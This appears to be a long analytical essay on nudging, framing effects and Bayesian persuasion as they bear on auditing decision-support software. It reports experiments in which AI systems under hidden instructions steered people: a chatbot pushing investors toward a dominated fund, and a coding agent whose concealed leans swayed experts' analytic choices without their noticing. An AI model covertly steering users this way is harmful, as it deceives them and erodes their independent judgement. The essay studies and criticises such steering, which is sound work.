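Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define, since it is unclear whether a graphic warning on a cigarette packet must also explain the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people can depend on reliable assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking, and roughly how the picture does so. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings, in the hope that smokers would drink instead, the public would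 rightly feel manipulated. Practice Fusion's pain menu is uncomfortably close to this invented case, because a doctor would normally assume that a treatment menu reflects medical judgement, but a drug company's marketing department had helped to design this one.

Uber showed its drivers maps that mixed current and predicted demand, which Susser and colleagues consider clearly manipulative. It also told drivers who were about to stop work that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues do not count this as manipulation, because it exploited people's attachment to goals openly. They would if Uber secretly timed the message to the days when a driver's bills fell due.

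Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, disputes the emphasis on secrecy and argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden. The disagreement matters less to auditors of decision support than it might seem, because the manipulation they need to find is usually hidden.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, and that it can occur even if the person would have made the same choice anyway, because it interferes with how she makes up her mind. Manipulation can therefore occur without control over the outcome, and vice versa, as the hospital case shows. The vendor deliberately hid a bonus that lifted Plan A above Plan B, but the manager preferred A to B anyway, so the bonus did not change her choice between them. The leftover price limit was an accident, and so not manipulation, but it kept her from getting Plan E.

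### What a hypernudge adds

Of Mills's three burdens, the *burden of avoidance* comes from repetition. Mills jokes that when a new driver declines to become an organ donor, no official runs after him down the street asking for just the kidneys. A hypernudge does keep prompting people after they refuse, so refusals that are each easy can together become a burden. If the hospital manager needs three minutes to consider and reject each prompt, five prompts use up 15 of her 20 minutes.

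The *burden of understanding* is the difficulty of working out how and why the system is steering. One proposed remedy lets users decide how much each factor counts. In Mills's illustration, a social network would rank posts by

Score = Ax + By + Cz

where x, y and z might be a post's popularity, its recency and its similarity to posts the user liked before. The user sets the weights A, B and C, which add up to 100%. Mills points out that the user still has no say in how the software measures similarity, or in which factors the formula includes. If a system uses 100 variables and lets people adjust five, someone else has chosen the five.

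Such controls may achieve little. Suppose the hospital's software let the manager raise the weight on each transfer from £5,000 to her own figure of £30,000. Plan E would still be missing, because the filter acts before the scoring. Plan A would still rank above Plan D, which she slightly prefers, because A would score 2.55 with the vendor's bonus and D would score 2.80. *Self++* (2026), a framework for designing AI assistance in extended reality, sets a more demanding standard: it lets users steer the weights, but also requires that they can always recognise, contest and revise how the system shapes their choices.

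The *burden of experimentation* arises because a system has to try different presentations to learn which ones work. Mills writes its task as

p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N)

where the outcome is whatever the designer wants and the letters stand for the many inputs that might affect it. To estimate *f*, the system may have to show people things that are not best for them. Mills cites a report that Google Maps has deliberately sent drivers on slower routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads. In professional work, someone other than the user may pay for the lesson. If planning software showed the manager a weaker plan to find out whether she would accept it, the extra patients in ambulances would be part of the cost of the vendor's data.

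### Replies to the critics

Sunstein (2016) answers in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people always choose within some choice architecture. For example, television viewers are more likely to pick channel 3 than channel 150, even when switching takes almost no effort. Sunstein adds that steering can promote a person's agency, as satellite navigation does by helping drivers reach their own destinations.

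Options have to be presented in some way, so choice architecture as such isn't objectionable. For the same reason, nobody can find out what the manager would have chosen with no presentation at all, and the comparison has to be with another fair presentation. Particular designs still need to be justified. A list must have an order, but it doesn't have to contain a secret bonus, and software doesn't have to prompt again after a refusal. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, accepts that no starting point is neutral but still finds the defence of automatic pension enrolment a little disingenuous, because although people may opt out, the policy is "designed in the hope that you won't do any choosing".

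Sunstein concedes much of this. He agrees that autonomy is at risk when choice architects disregard people's own ends or seriously limit their ability to opt out. He also discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans, in which large majorities accepted most nudges but only 42.9% of the Americans accepted a default that made people organ donors. He takes this to mean that people object when choice architects use people's inertia or inattention against them. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, Sunstein (2025) calls it pointless to object to nudging in general but reasonable to object to particular nudges. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), a chapter of the same book, he supports such a moral right and describes some uses of hidden terms and automatic enrolment as theft. Sunstein, the leading defender of nudges, now disagrees with their critics mainly about particular cases.

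Another reply is that a predictable choice can still be free. Nearly everyone offered a glass of water and a glass of poison will take the water, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Erinakis (2020) sets a higher standard in *What Makes Free Will Free*, which starts from John Stuart Mill's chapter on liberty and necessity and ties free will to genuine creativity, which is impossible to predict. That standard is too high for choosing a ward plan, where competent people with the same aims should often reach the same answer.

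The reply therefore succeeds, and it gives another reason not to infer control from a high follow rate. If a waiter recommends water over poison, almost everyone follows his recommendation, but they would still take the water if he recommended the poison. When managers approve nearly all of the software's first choices, an auditor should check what predicts the approvals. The managers may well be choosing freely if the content of the plans and their own priorities are enough to predict what they approve. They probably aren't choosing freely if an auditor can predict the approvals just from which plan came first, whatever the plans contain.

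The reply that does most damage to Yeung's argument concerns her premise that nudges bypass reasoning. According to *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of just that kind. The manager might take the top plan because software that has compared 40 plans probably knows something. That is a sensible inference, and she needn't examine all 40 plans to be moved by a good reason. (Whether she reasons well from what she sees is a separate matter.)

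But the inference is sensible only if the ranking reflects her aims, or at least the hospital's. The hidden bonus makes her reason for trusting the list misleading. Yeung's charge of deception therefore applies more narrowly, to cases where the choice architect conceals something that would make people stop relying on the presentation, whether or not the presentation bypasses their reasoning. A random order that favours whichever plan comes first may exploit inattention, but it does not deceive people in this way if it is labelled as random on the screen.

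### When a choice is nominal

These arguments support calling a choice nominal if the person is formally allowed to pick another option, the options differ in ways that matter to her or to the people affected, and replacing the presentation she saw with a fair one that leans differently would almost always change the outcome.

A reasonable convention is that "almost always" means at least 95% of people in her position pick the favoured option under each presentation. Suppose 100 managers see the hospital's plans with the cheapest first, and 96 approve the cheapest. The software then sorts the same plans by the number of transfers, and 97 approve the plan with the fewest. Both orders are fair and both screens show the same facts, but at least 93 of the 100 managers would have changed their decision with the order, so their choices are nominal. If the flip effect were 30 percentage points,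 the presentation would still matter a good deal, but many of the managers would be deciding on other grounds.

The comparison has to cover which plans the software shows as well as their order. Suppose 95% of managers approve Plan A on the original screen, which omits ten plans, but 95% choose one of those ten once the software displays them fairly. The approvals of Plan A on the original screen are then nominal too.

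A manager cannot make the same decision twice as if for the first time, so the criterion applies primarily to a kind of decision made with a particular system. An individual manager may be an exception. If the record shows that she opened the full list, looked at Plan E and rejected it because she doubted the temporary wards would be ready in time, she made her own choice even if most of her colleagues did not.

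The difficulty of choosing otherwise and the person's aims determine what to do about the result, although neither is part of the criterion. Difficulty often explains why nearly everyone takes the option that the presentation favours, and a designer can reduce it. Aims help to decide whether anyone has a complaint. A driver who obeys every instruction from her navigation system makes only nominal choices at the junctions, but she makes a real choice of destination. Bovens likewise sees little to object to when people set up nudges for themselves. The same applies to a manager who has tested some software and decided to let it order the bed linen, and she remains answerable for relying on it. She could not have properly decided to rely on a ranking if the vendor had hidden from her a bonus that affected it.

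A choice can also be manipulated without being nominal. Even if Practice Fusion's menu seldom settled doctors' choices, the doctors who used it had a complaint, because it concealed whose aims it served. Any patient who received an opioid because of the menu had a complaint too.

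## Deciding whether a rational judgement was possible

A manager may be free to choose another plan and still be unable to judge which plan is better. Her ability to judge depends partly on how well she reasons and partly on the information she has. People with complete and accurate information sometimes contradict themselves when its wording changes. Even a flawless reasoner can reach the conclusion somebody else wanted if that person decided what evidence she would see.

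### The same facts in different words

*Description invariance* is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. If the hospital's block of wards holds 100 patients, a plan to transfer 45 of them is also a plan to keep 55, and a manager who approves it under one description should approve it under the other. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently.

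The standard example is from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read about people saved and another group read about people dying:

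| Group | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 152 students | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| 155 students | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

The two certain programmes are the same (600 − 400 = 200), and so are the two gambles. But support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

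They explain it with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people does not seem three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths do not seem 1.5 times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to a certain 400. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, while "die" makes it no deaths.

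Tversky and Kahneman compare a reversal of preference to a traveller in the mountains finding that which of two peaks looks taller depends on the viewpoint. At least one of the impressions must be wrong, even if the traveller cannot learn the true heights. They add that finding a reversal doesn't show which of the two preferences to abandon, and that it may be sensible to act on the first description if looking for others takes too much effort.

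### When it is reasonable to respond to wording

Some researchers deny that framing effects are errors. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that description invariance holds only if the two descriptions carry the same information and the person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They think both conditions often fail.

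Descriptions can carry different information because people don't choose their words at random. A speaker is more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full a moment ago. In an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues recount, people playing research supervisors gave a team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Two of the researchers later asked other participants to describe a strong or a weak team, and found that they were more likely to mention successes when the team was strong. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie conclude in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being *information equivalent*.

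This defence works only if the choice of words depends on the merits of the option. Suppose the planning software describes plans that use the vendor's booking service by how many patients stay, and all other plans by how many leave. The wording then indicates which plans bring the vendor revenue. If an adaptive system instead picks whichever wording this manager has accepted before, its choice shows, at most, what works on her. If she interprets the wording as she would a colleague's, an otherwise sound habit will mislead her.

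People can stop reading meaning into a frame when they know that the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, paired 146 students as messengers and guessers. In the first 16 rounds, both scored if the guesser was right, and the messengers' choice of frame was informative. In the next 16, the messenger scored only if the guesser was wrong. Messengers then stopped choosing frames consistently, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 participants and found that framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker's interests competed with the listener's. Restricting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced the effects only occasionally, so people may keep reading meaning into wording that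 a template fixed long ago. Unlike the guessers, the hospital manager also has no scoring rule to show her that the vendor's interests compete with hers.

The defence also doesn't clearly cover the disease problem. Both programmes are described in the same wording, so the defence must explain why "saved" would recommend the certain one over the other, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established this. They also report an experiment by Kühberger in which the effect disappeared when the certain option was described in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. Fisher, a researcher at University College London, argues that people who don't recognise two descriptions as equivalent may not be violating description invariance. If so, the person choosing can be excused, but whoever wrote the screen bears more responsibility.

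The other defence starts from incomplete preferences. Because the hospital manager values avoiding a transfer at £30,000, she should prefer Plan E to Plan A whichever description she sees. But suppose she could say only that avoiding a transfer is worth between £10,000 and £40,000. Plan E's extra cost, about £18,000 per transfer avoided, falls within that range, so her values would not rank the two plans. If she picked A under one description and E under another, neither choice would be a mistake.

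Values can also conflict. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that a rational person facing such a conflict looks at the problem through several frames and thinks critically about how they differ. Their example is Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. A manager who responds both to a description of the ward plans that mentions patients far from their families and to one that mentions what else the money could pay for is reasoning well, because each description brings out a different real reason.

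Bermúdez's defence requires that the person can move between the frames. It fails when the screen supplies only one, because the person then never meets the conflict they were supposed to think through. The failure is worst when the choice architect picked that frame to get a particular answer. McKenzie and colleagues add that Bermúdez does not use this account to explain simple cases like the disease problem. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe that people can always reframe an issue for themselves, but this is true only if they have the facts. The manager cannot turn 45 transfers into 55 patients who stay unless she knows that there are 100 patients.

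When asked, people do not consistently regard reversals as errors. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, treat invariance as a criterion of rational choice, and McKenzie and colleagues quote them as saying, without data, that puzzled respondents wish to obey it. When Frisch asked people who had reversed themselves on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that the two versions deserved the same treatment. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants on average rated different answers as very slightly reasonable, and reading arguments for and against made almost no difference. These findings remove one of the main grounds for calling the reversals irrational, but they do not vindicate them, because people can be wrong about their own reasoning. A framing effect shows that the wording influenced the choice, but showing that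 the person reasoned badly requires further evidence.

### Steering a perfect reasoner

A choice architect can steer even someone who is never swayed by a change of wording. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case.

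He may not lie or hide anything, because the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he chooses what the investigation will be: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The best investigation from his point of view always incriminates a guilty defendant, clears four-sevenths of the innocent ones, and incriminates the other three-sevenths. Among 100 defendants it gives these results:

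| | Incriminating report | Clearing report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The judge applies Bayes's rule to an incriminating report:

P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Half of the defendants with incriminating reports are guilty, which just meets her standard. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He can't get more convictions, because if the investigation incriminated one more innocent defendant, fewer than half of those with incriminating reports would be guilty, and she would acquit them all.

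The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate, even though her reasoning is perfect and every report is true. If she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, she would have been right in 70 cases. With the investigation, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right in 70 cases.

Frey and Ethayarajh describe this model as a popular way to formalise a nudge. The choice architect decides what information the person receives but does not change the options or their consequences. A vendor that decides which facts about a ward plan appear on the screen is in the prosecutor's position.

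A stricter judge is harder to steer. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, at least that share of the people she convicts must be guilty. Since only 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can get at most a fraction 0.3/*t* of defendants convicted. That is 60% when *t* is 0.5 and 33% when *t* is 0.9. The prosecutor keeps some advantage at any standard short of certainty. Robertson likewise finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge has an extreme aversion to convicting the innocent, so long as he doesn't underestimate that aversion.

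All of this assumes that the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, so she can read an incriminating report as a 50% chance of guilt and no more. Suppose instead that she doesn't know how he selected the evidence, and that a hypothetical forensic test incriminates every guilty defendant and 10% of innocent ones. After one incriminating test, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%. But suppose the prosecutor runs ten independent tests and shows her only an incriminating one, if there is one. An innocent defendant passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so about 46 of the 70 innocent defendants end up with an incriminating result. The probability of guilt given such a result is therefore 30/76, or about 40%, and a judge who knew about the ten tests would acquit. This judge thinks there was only one test, so she convicts 76 of the 100 defendants and is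 right in only 54 cases. If she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the judge understands the arrangement, the prosecutor cannot do better than in their model by communicating in any other way. In this example, he can get more than 60% of defendants convicted only if she misunderstands how he selected what she sees. She might also suspect selection but be unable to check it. If she then disregards everything he shows her, she acquits all 30 guilty defendants, including those an honest test would have caught. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a position between trust and suspicion, in which a firm reads a central bank's report and decides how much to invest without knowing whether a political leader influenced the report. A hospital manager reading a vendor's ranking is in much the same position.

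### Dominated options

We can usually explain a strange choice by supposing that the person has unusual values. Perhaps the manager cares less about transfers than she said. That explanation fails when someone chooses a dominated option, which is worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none, so dominated options provide the clearest test of whether a choice went wrong.

People rarely choose such an option when they can see that it is dominated. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair of answers, from 73% of the students, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives:

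- sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
- risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

The unpopular pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined versions to 86 other students, all of them chose the better pair. In a smaller version with real payments, 60% still chose the worse pair. The students did not want a worse deal, but splitting the decision in two kept them from noticing that they had chosen one.

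Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a chatbot can lead people to a dominated option. They ran the experiment online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, some of whom played banks or advisers. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and first chose an amount, *x*, to put into an index fund every period. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

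The final value of the fund is (*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth, where *x* is the amount invested and growth is the same for both providers. Before growth, an investment of 100 gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B, so B is better however the index moves. An investment of 45 gives 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, so A is better. The two are equal at about 66.7. Because investors fixed *x* before they saw the exact fees, one provider always dominated the other by the time they chose, and no attitude to risk could justify taking the worse one.

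A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini knew each investor's *x* and both sets of fees. Greubel and colleagues instructed it to promote one provider, picked at random, and gave it no persuasion techniques. They told investors nothing about this instruction. In a separate check with a neutral request, the model had identified the better provider 99% of the time. Other investors got advice from a person who would earn £2.50 if they chose a particular provider. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better one:

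| Source of advice | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the dominated provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with an interest disclosed | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one. The flip effect, which is the difference between these two conditions, was about 53 points, compared with 31 for lay advisers. These choices were still not nominal by the 95% convention, since about a third of investors resisted the bad advice.

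The bank's chatbot had a flip effect of about 55 points, so disclosing an interest did not measurably weaken it. This need not contradict the experiments in which people learned to ignore a competitor's wording, because Leong and McKenzie's guessers knew that the messenger won only when they lost. The investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. The bank's interest might have coincided with their own, and they could not tell which way to correct.

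The comparison with professionals is less secure because only 200 investors received their advice. When both promoted the dominated provider, the difference between professionals and the chatbots was not statistically significant. The chatbot's advantage over lay advisers is clear in both directions, at 10 and 14 points. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts for persuasiveness, and the chatbot's higher ratings accounted for much of its advantage over humans, though they treat this as only suggestive. Investors could also see whether their adviser was a machine, which may have affected how much they trusted the advice.

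These investors had everything they needed for a rational judgement. The screen showed both options with both fees, and they knew their own *x*. They could have turned the purchase fee into a percentage of *x* and added it to the final fee. At 100 units that gives 11% for A and 9% for B, and with the fees in this experiment the lower total always identifies the better provider. Few people seem to have done anything like this. Among those for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose it without advice, and Greubel and colleagues suspect that many just looked for the lower management fee, which was B's. When the neutral chatbot promoted A, the share of that group choosing it rose to 74.4%.

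Among investors for whom B was better, 87.7% chose well unaided, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted A. On this basis, Greubel and colleagues reasonably doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But some of the unaided investors probably chose well by luck, through the same rule of thumb, so the chatbot may have overridden less understanding than the 87.7% suggests. The stakes were also tiny. By the payoff formula, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units a period about 6 pence on average, which gave them little reason to do the sums. With larger stakes, investors might have checked more, or relied more on advice.

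Investors had little sense of having been misled. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms should not recommend a dominated product unless they can document a reason specific to the client. This rule would catch the bad advice in their experiment but miss the hospital's Plan A, because Plan E spares more patients at a higher cost, so neither plan dominates the other. To assess a choice like that, an auditor has to examine what the manager had available when choosing.

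### What a person needs in order to judge

If the manager lacked any of the following, a poor choice is weak evidence that she reasoned badly. If she had them all and still approved a dominated plan, the failure was probably hers.

1. The missing options, or at least the best of them by her own measure, such as Plan E.

2. The selection rule, in enough detail to estimate how often the screen would favour a plan that isn't the best one for her. The judge could make that estimate because she knew how many innocent people the investigation would incriminate. A note that the software ranks plans by "overall suitability" would not let the manager make it.

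3. Independent evidence, from a source that the choice architect does not control. Suppose the judge who faces the prosecutor's best investigation also hears a witness who is right 80% of the time, whatever the prosecutor does. Of the 60 defendants with incriminating reports, she now convicts 24 guilty and 6 innocent ones, and her correct verdicts rise from 70 to 88 in 100. (A prosecutor who expected the witness would design a different investigation.) A second report from the same vendor's software would not have this value.

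4. Time to open the rejected plans, restate the displayed ones in the opposite frame and ask somebody else. Time is of little use to a person who sees no reason to spend it: the fund investors could send the chatbot up to ten messages, and most often sent one.

5. A standard of her own, preferably in writing before she sees the recommendation. With a figure per transfer she can compare plans in the same way whether the screen counts the patients who leave or the patients who stay. If she has no figure, the description is likely to supply one for her.

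## Testing how far a system's lean settles a decision

If a hospital group's managers approve the planning software's first choice nine times in ten, the group can't tell from that rate alone whether the software is steering the managers or they would have picked the same plans anyway.

A user can also influence the system. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents were told to choose, among defensible analyses of a data set, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The agents' numerical estimates hardly changed, but one agent's written conclusions supported the hypothesis almost every time. A researcher who believed the hypothesis and gave this instruction would have steered that agent into near-perfect agreement.

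Asking people what influenced them is not a reliable test. An article in The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet they anchored on the listed prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

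### Follow rate and flip effect

An experimenter can separate these explanations by flipping a coin to choose which option the software favours, because the flip is unrelated to the merits of the options or the tastes of the person choosing. If people choose A more often when the software favours A than when it favours B, the software's lean caused the difference, apart from any part due to chance.

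Let *a* be the probability that a person chooses A when the system leans toward A, and *b* the probability that she chooses A when it leans toward B. The flip effect is *a* − *b*. She follows a lean toward A with probability *a* and a lean toward B with probability 1 − *b*. If each lean occurs in half the decisions,

follow rate = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

and therefore

flip effect = 2 × follow rate − 1

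A follow rate of 86% means a flip effect of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points, regardless of how popular each option is. For example, if 95% choose A under a lean toward A and 23% choose it under a lean toward B, the follow rate is (95 + 77)/2 = 86% and the flip effect is 95 − 23 = 72 points.

The remaining 14 points of the follow rate come from chance agreement. If nobody goes against a lean out of contrariness, 72% of people choose whatever the system favours and 28% choose on other grounds. For half of that 28%, the system happens to favour the option they would have picked anyway.

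The formula fails when the leans are unbalanced, as they usually are in the records of a working system. Suppose 90% of managers choose Plan A whatever the screen shows, and the software leans toward A in 90% of cases. Their choices match the lean in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, but the flip effect is zero.

### The Anthropic trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports this kind of experiment on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a measure has had. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the trial on 27 October 2026. The trial tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

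Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. The analyst had to use the cooperative's data to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or closing it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), the board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

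Before making a recommendation, participants faced four choices, each with two defensible options. For every participant and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and another flip decided its lean on the final recommendation. The agent received its leans in hidden instructions, which also required it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. Nobody told the participants about the leans.

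The options below follow the diagram of Turner's (2026) design in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The follow rates come from *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel. The last column uses the formula above, so it is approximate wherever the coin did not split the participants evenly.

| Choice | The two options | Follow rate | Implied flip effect |
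|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity measure | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or equally per farm | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% | 64 points |
| Coverage | All member farms, or only enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

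Across the four choices, participants followed the lean 86% of the time, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the flip effect at 72 points. A chatbot had a smaller effect on the fund investors, about 53 points, but unlike these analysts, the investors could have worked out which option was better. About one in seven choices went against the lean, so the choices were still not nominal by the 95% convention.

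Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued for one. When the agent then favoured the other option, 60% of them switched, compared with 6% when it favoured theirs. The paper's estimate of the gap is 53 points. The 60% has to be read against the 6%, because people also change their minds without advice. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) had people choose among bundles of tasks that they would then have to do. When unexpectedly allowed to reconsider each choice against a bundle they had rejected, people reversed about one choice in six.

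The switching rates describe a minority of the decisions, because in 77% of them the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report by the German technology site KIberblick. The researchers suspect that many participants had no view at that point, and that the agent was usually supplying a first opinion rather than changing an existing one.

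Ifeng reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the effect. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between junior and senior analysts.

### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The main analysis, which adjusts for some characteristics of the participants, estimates the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the lean had no effect.) An Italian report, TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, gives the unadjusted p-value as 0.037. It also says both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only gaps in the predicted direction.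 Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, putting both above the usual limit of 0.05. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, again too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.110).

By this stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, and a prediction rule fitted to so few people can look more accurate than it is. Still, the result fits the way the task worked, because even an analyst who compared her estimate with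 the threshold on her own would be using a number the agent had helped to produce.

### How small influences add up

A person who follows the lean on each of four independent choices with probability 0.86 follows all four with probability 0.86⁴, or 55%. If the leans had no influence, she would match all four by chance with probability 0.5⁴, or 6%. Multiplying the four separate rates from the trial (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81) also gives 55%.

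Assuming independence simplifies matters, because someone who follows one lean may be more likely to follow the next. Given the trial's four rates, the share of participants following every lean could be anywhere from 45%, if nobody departed from more than one, to 81%, if all the departures came from the same few people.

Weak leans can add up too. Suppose, for illustration, that all four leans push the estimate of the service's benefit upward, and that the service passes the board's threshold only if at least three of the choices go that way:

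| Follow rate on each choice | Flip effect on each choice | All four go with the lean | At least three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 6% | 31% |
| 60% | 20 points | 13% | 48% |
| 75% | 50 points | 32% | 74% |
| 86% | 72 points | 55% | 90% |

At a follow rate of 60%, the service passes 48% of the time if all four leans push the estimate upward and 18% if they all push it downward. A flip effect of 20 percentage points on each choice therefore produces one of about 30 points on the conclusion. At a follow rate of 86%, the service passes 90% of the time with upward leans and 1% with downward leans. An organisation that checks only the final recommendation for bias would miss this, because all the steering happens earlier.

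### How the participants explained their choices

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked for their reasons, however, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as those who gave it more of the credit. Participants who had followed every lean were as confident as the rest. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned.

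These answers don't show that anyone was lying. Estado de Minas' *Pessoa escolhe uma foto, recebe outra sem perceber e ainda explica* (2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Some people noticed nothing and explained why they preferred it. The analysts' situation was less extreme, because they knew what they had chosen and could give good reasons for it. They may also have thought that a question about a statistical method called for statistical reasons, not an account of who suggested it. Either way, a well-argued justification gives an auditor poor evidence that the person reached the decision without the software. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which most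 people found even advisers with a hidden aim helpful, so approval of the adviser is no better evidence.

### Limits of the trial

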